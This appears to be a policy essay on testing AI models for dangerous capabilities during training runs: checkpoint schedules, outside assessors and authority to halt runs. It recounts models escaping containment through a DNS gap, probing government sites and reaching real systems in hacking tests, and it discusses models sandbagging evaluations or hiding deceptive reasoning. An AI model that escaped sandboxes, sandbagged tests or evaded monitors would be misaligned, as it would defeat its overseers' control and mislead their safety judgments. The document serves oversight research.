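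A developer following the procedure would have gone back to step 1 after the outage. The models were practising exploits, which was enough to justify a new hacking test, whatever the run was supposed to reward. The test would not have shown that the models would attack another company, because it measures ability rather than tendency. But a high score would have been a strong reason not to resume the run with only the known flaws patched.

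OpenAI later paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, after determining that Astra might be at the Critical level, it also began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran that model with tools, including outside training and evaluation. A result obtained during development thus changed the safeguards while the model was still unreleased.

The second escape happened on September 20, during a training task that involved searching for information. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that the agent was supposed to use an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet.

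OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge. Training resumed on October 1, and OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

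No public evidence shows that the September run made the model better at hacking, and the model may have had the skill for months. Even so, the case shows that a run's subject is a poor guide to which skills matter during it. Containment depends on how well the model can get around network restrictions, so a developer needs a recent hacking score before any run with tools, even one that rewards only search or mathematics.

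### One checkpoint or several

Testing only the final checkpoint takes the least work, and it measures the version that people will use. But the result comes too late for the developer to change the run, and it can't show when a skill appeared. For a run that could reach an alarm level, a sensible minimum is three checkpoints: the one immediately before the run, one from before the earliest point at which the model might cross that level, and the release candidate.

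Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), has proposed that outsiders carry out "training-run assessments". An assessor would examine several checkpoints, the training data and the developer's decisions during the run, instead of testing only the finished model. Apollo worries that, for part of the run, a model might reason openly about deceiving its trainers, and later learn to hide this reasoning. It thinks scheming, if it arises, would more likely than not be detectable during training and much harder to find at the end, though it stresses its uncertainty. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

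The case for testing capabilities this way doesn't depend on that prediction. A dangerous skill usually remains in the finished model, where testers can find it once they have removed refusals. Earlier tests mainly give developers time to prepare safeguards and a better chance of finding what caused the skill. The one overlap with Apollo's concern is that a model might learn partway through a run to fail dangerous-capability tests on purpose. An earlier checkpoint could then score higher than the final one, so an unexplained fall in a score is worth investigating.

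Apollo's proposal has three parts, each of which can be adapted:

- For checkpoint tests, an assessor can send the developer a fixed set of tasks to run, or work with the checkpoints directly. A fixed set of hacking tasks is easy to repeat every 500 steps. The developer should return complete transcripts, because scores alone would hide formatting errors and refusals. Direct access is better for a full test, since assessors can then adjust the prompts and tools to get the model's best performance.
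- In a data inspection, the assessor looks at what the run rewarded. Apollo suggests starting with two nearby checkpoints that behave differently and examining only the data used between them. If a hacking score jumped between steps 1,500 and 2,000, this would show whether security tasks came just before it, and the developer would have to reveal only a small part of its data.
- A process review covers the changes a developer made during the run and what prompted them. For capabilities, the important entries are new task types, tools and limits on answer length, since each can invalidate an earlier forecast.

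Apollo also suggests developing the methods on an old training run, where the secrets are less valuable. This would be especially useful for capabilities, because running today's hacking tasks on saved checkpoints from an old run would show the fastest observed gain, a figure that step 5 requires and many developers may not have.

Parts of this approach are already in use. OpenAI has agreed to let METR assess misaligned behaviour in its largest RL run to date. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that include access to relevant checkpoints and to transcripts from training and evaluation. The assessment concerns alignment, but the same access would let METR trace how a dangerous skill developed.

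### All domains or the likely ones

Testing every domain in full after every run would be safest in principle, but it would waste specialists' time on unchanged domains, and developers might respond by making each test shallower. Testing only the domains that seem likely to improve takes less work, but it relies on predictions that can easily be wrong. For example, Gemma unexpectedly got better at tool use after mathematics training.

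Screening widely and testing a few domains in full is a reasonable compromise. If a developer runs the automated screens even where the convention lets it skip them, "no new test" mainly means skipping the studies that need people.

The developer can also check the rule itself. After every few runs, it could randomly pick one domain that had not been fully tested and test it in full. If the results often fall outside the forecast ranges, the ranges are too narrow. Without these checks, the developer would learn how accurate its forecasts were only in the domains it already worried about.

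METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of one model at its public release, at least for risks from misalignment. Periodic assessments would also suit capability testing, since they could cover internal models and gains that add up over several runs. They would complement tests during a run, which could catch a dangerous skill that appears soon after an assessment ends.

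### The developer's own staff or outsiders

A developer's staff can test a checkpoint within hours of its creation and know how it was trained, but their company loses time and money if the score is high. Outside evaluators have less reason to hope for a low score, but their findings depend on what the developer lets them see.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report when they wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning supported its conclusions but could not rerun its tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

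Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. Later capability tests are therefore very important, because an RL run that makes a model more capable weakens the main reason for thinking it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

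The reviewers also saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. So just reading an unredacted report can change an outsider's view, although it can't confirm that the report is accurate.

For the second review, in November, METR had extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so better access may not explain the sharper finding. But outsiders can hardly tell from a company's summary alone whether a model has crossed a threshold.

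Preparing evidence for outsiders can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

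In November, OpenAI began a more ambitious arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions.

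NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw but harder to justify for a capability score, because the score may be the reason to delay a release.

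The developer's own staff are the right people to do frequent screens and tests during a run. Outsiders add most by checking a sample of that work and carrying out full tests near an alarm level. To check the scoping decision, they need the list of tasks the run rewarded and the forecast for each domain, dated before the run began. They also need transcripts from the checkpoints before and after the run, and the chance to rerun some tasks on a checkpoint they choose. Without the dated forecast, a developer could widen its forecast range after seeing the score and claim it had expected a surprising result.

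### Who may stop the run

Someone should decide in advance what happens when a checkpoint reaches the alarm level. In the example, they might record that training will pause if a checkpoint scores 50% on hacking, and resume once the safeguards for the next risk level are working.

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company's September 2026 guidelines share this power among more people. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers of a run's safety case include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto it. Someone from another team must first look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the team running the training must reply.

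Giving each reviewer a veto is better than having a single decision-maker, because one worried reviewer can block a decision. But the reviewers are all senior staff at the company that wants the model. It would help to add a board member or outside assessor who can at least demand a delay, particularly if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

The authority to stop a run also has to work in practice. In the September escape, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job running a model and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision.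 Stopping a run because of a capability score is less urgent than stopping an escape, but developers should rehearse it too. The named person also needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

### Cost, delay and false alarms

Automated tests use little computing power compared with training. The biology screen in the example needs 2,000 answers from each checkpoint, about 0.1% of the number the model wrote during the 200-step mathematics run described earlier. Even a complete network attack can cost as little as $50 in computing. Developers already use far more computing power on other safeguards. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the model activity it covers.

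Specialists are the expensive part of a full test, so the rule reserves full tests for domains that could reach an alarm level. A smaller developer without its own biologists could share a test with other developers or pay an outside group to run it. If it can't afford either, it can set a lower alarm level for the screen and add safeguards when the model reaches that level.

Testing during the run causes less delay than testing at the end, because training can usually continue while testers work on a saved checkpoint. The longest-gap calculation already allows for the steps that run during testing. Planning before the run also gives the developer time to book experts. Some delay is unavoidable when a result near the alarm level arrives just before release, but a developer who had tested at step 500 would probably have expected that result. Unplanned halts can be worse. OpenAI's September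 pause stopped work on all its most capable models, and the company decided to retrain from scratch the one that had escaped.

Many full tests will find the model well below its alarm level, but developers should not count these as false alarms. If hacking rises from 34% to 42% in the example, the test replaces a forecast of up to 59% with a measurement and improves the forecast for the next run. Developers should still be slow to narrow their forecast ranges after a few such results. Even if ten runs in a row stay within the forecast, the true share of runs that exceed it could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

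A false alarm occurs when a model whose true success rate is below the level reaches it by luck. Suppose the level is 50%, the test has 100 independent hacking tasks, and the model's true success rate is 47%. It would still score 50% or more about 30% of the time. Requiring a second high score on new tasks before acting would cut that to about 9%, but it would also miss more models whose true rate is above the level. A model with a true rate of 53% would be missed about 24% of the time with one test and about 43% of the time if it had to pass two. It is safer to add temporary safeguards after the first high score, run the second test, and then decide based on the combined result.
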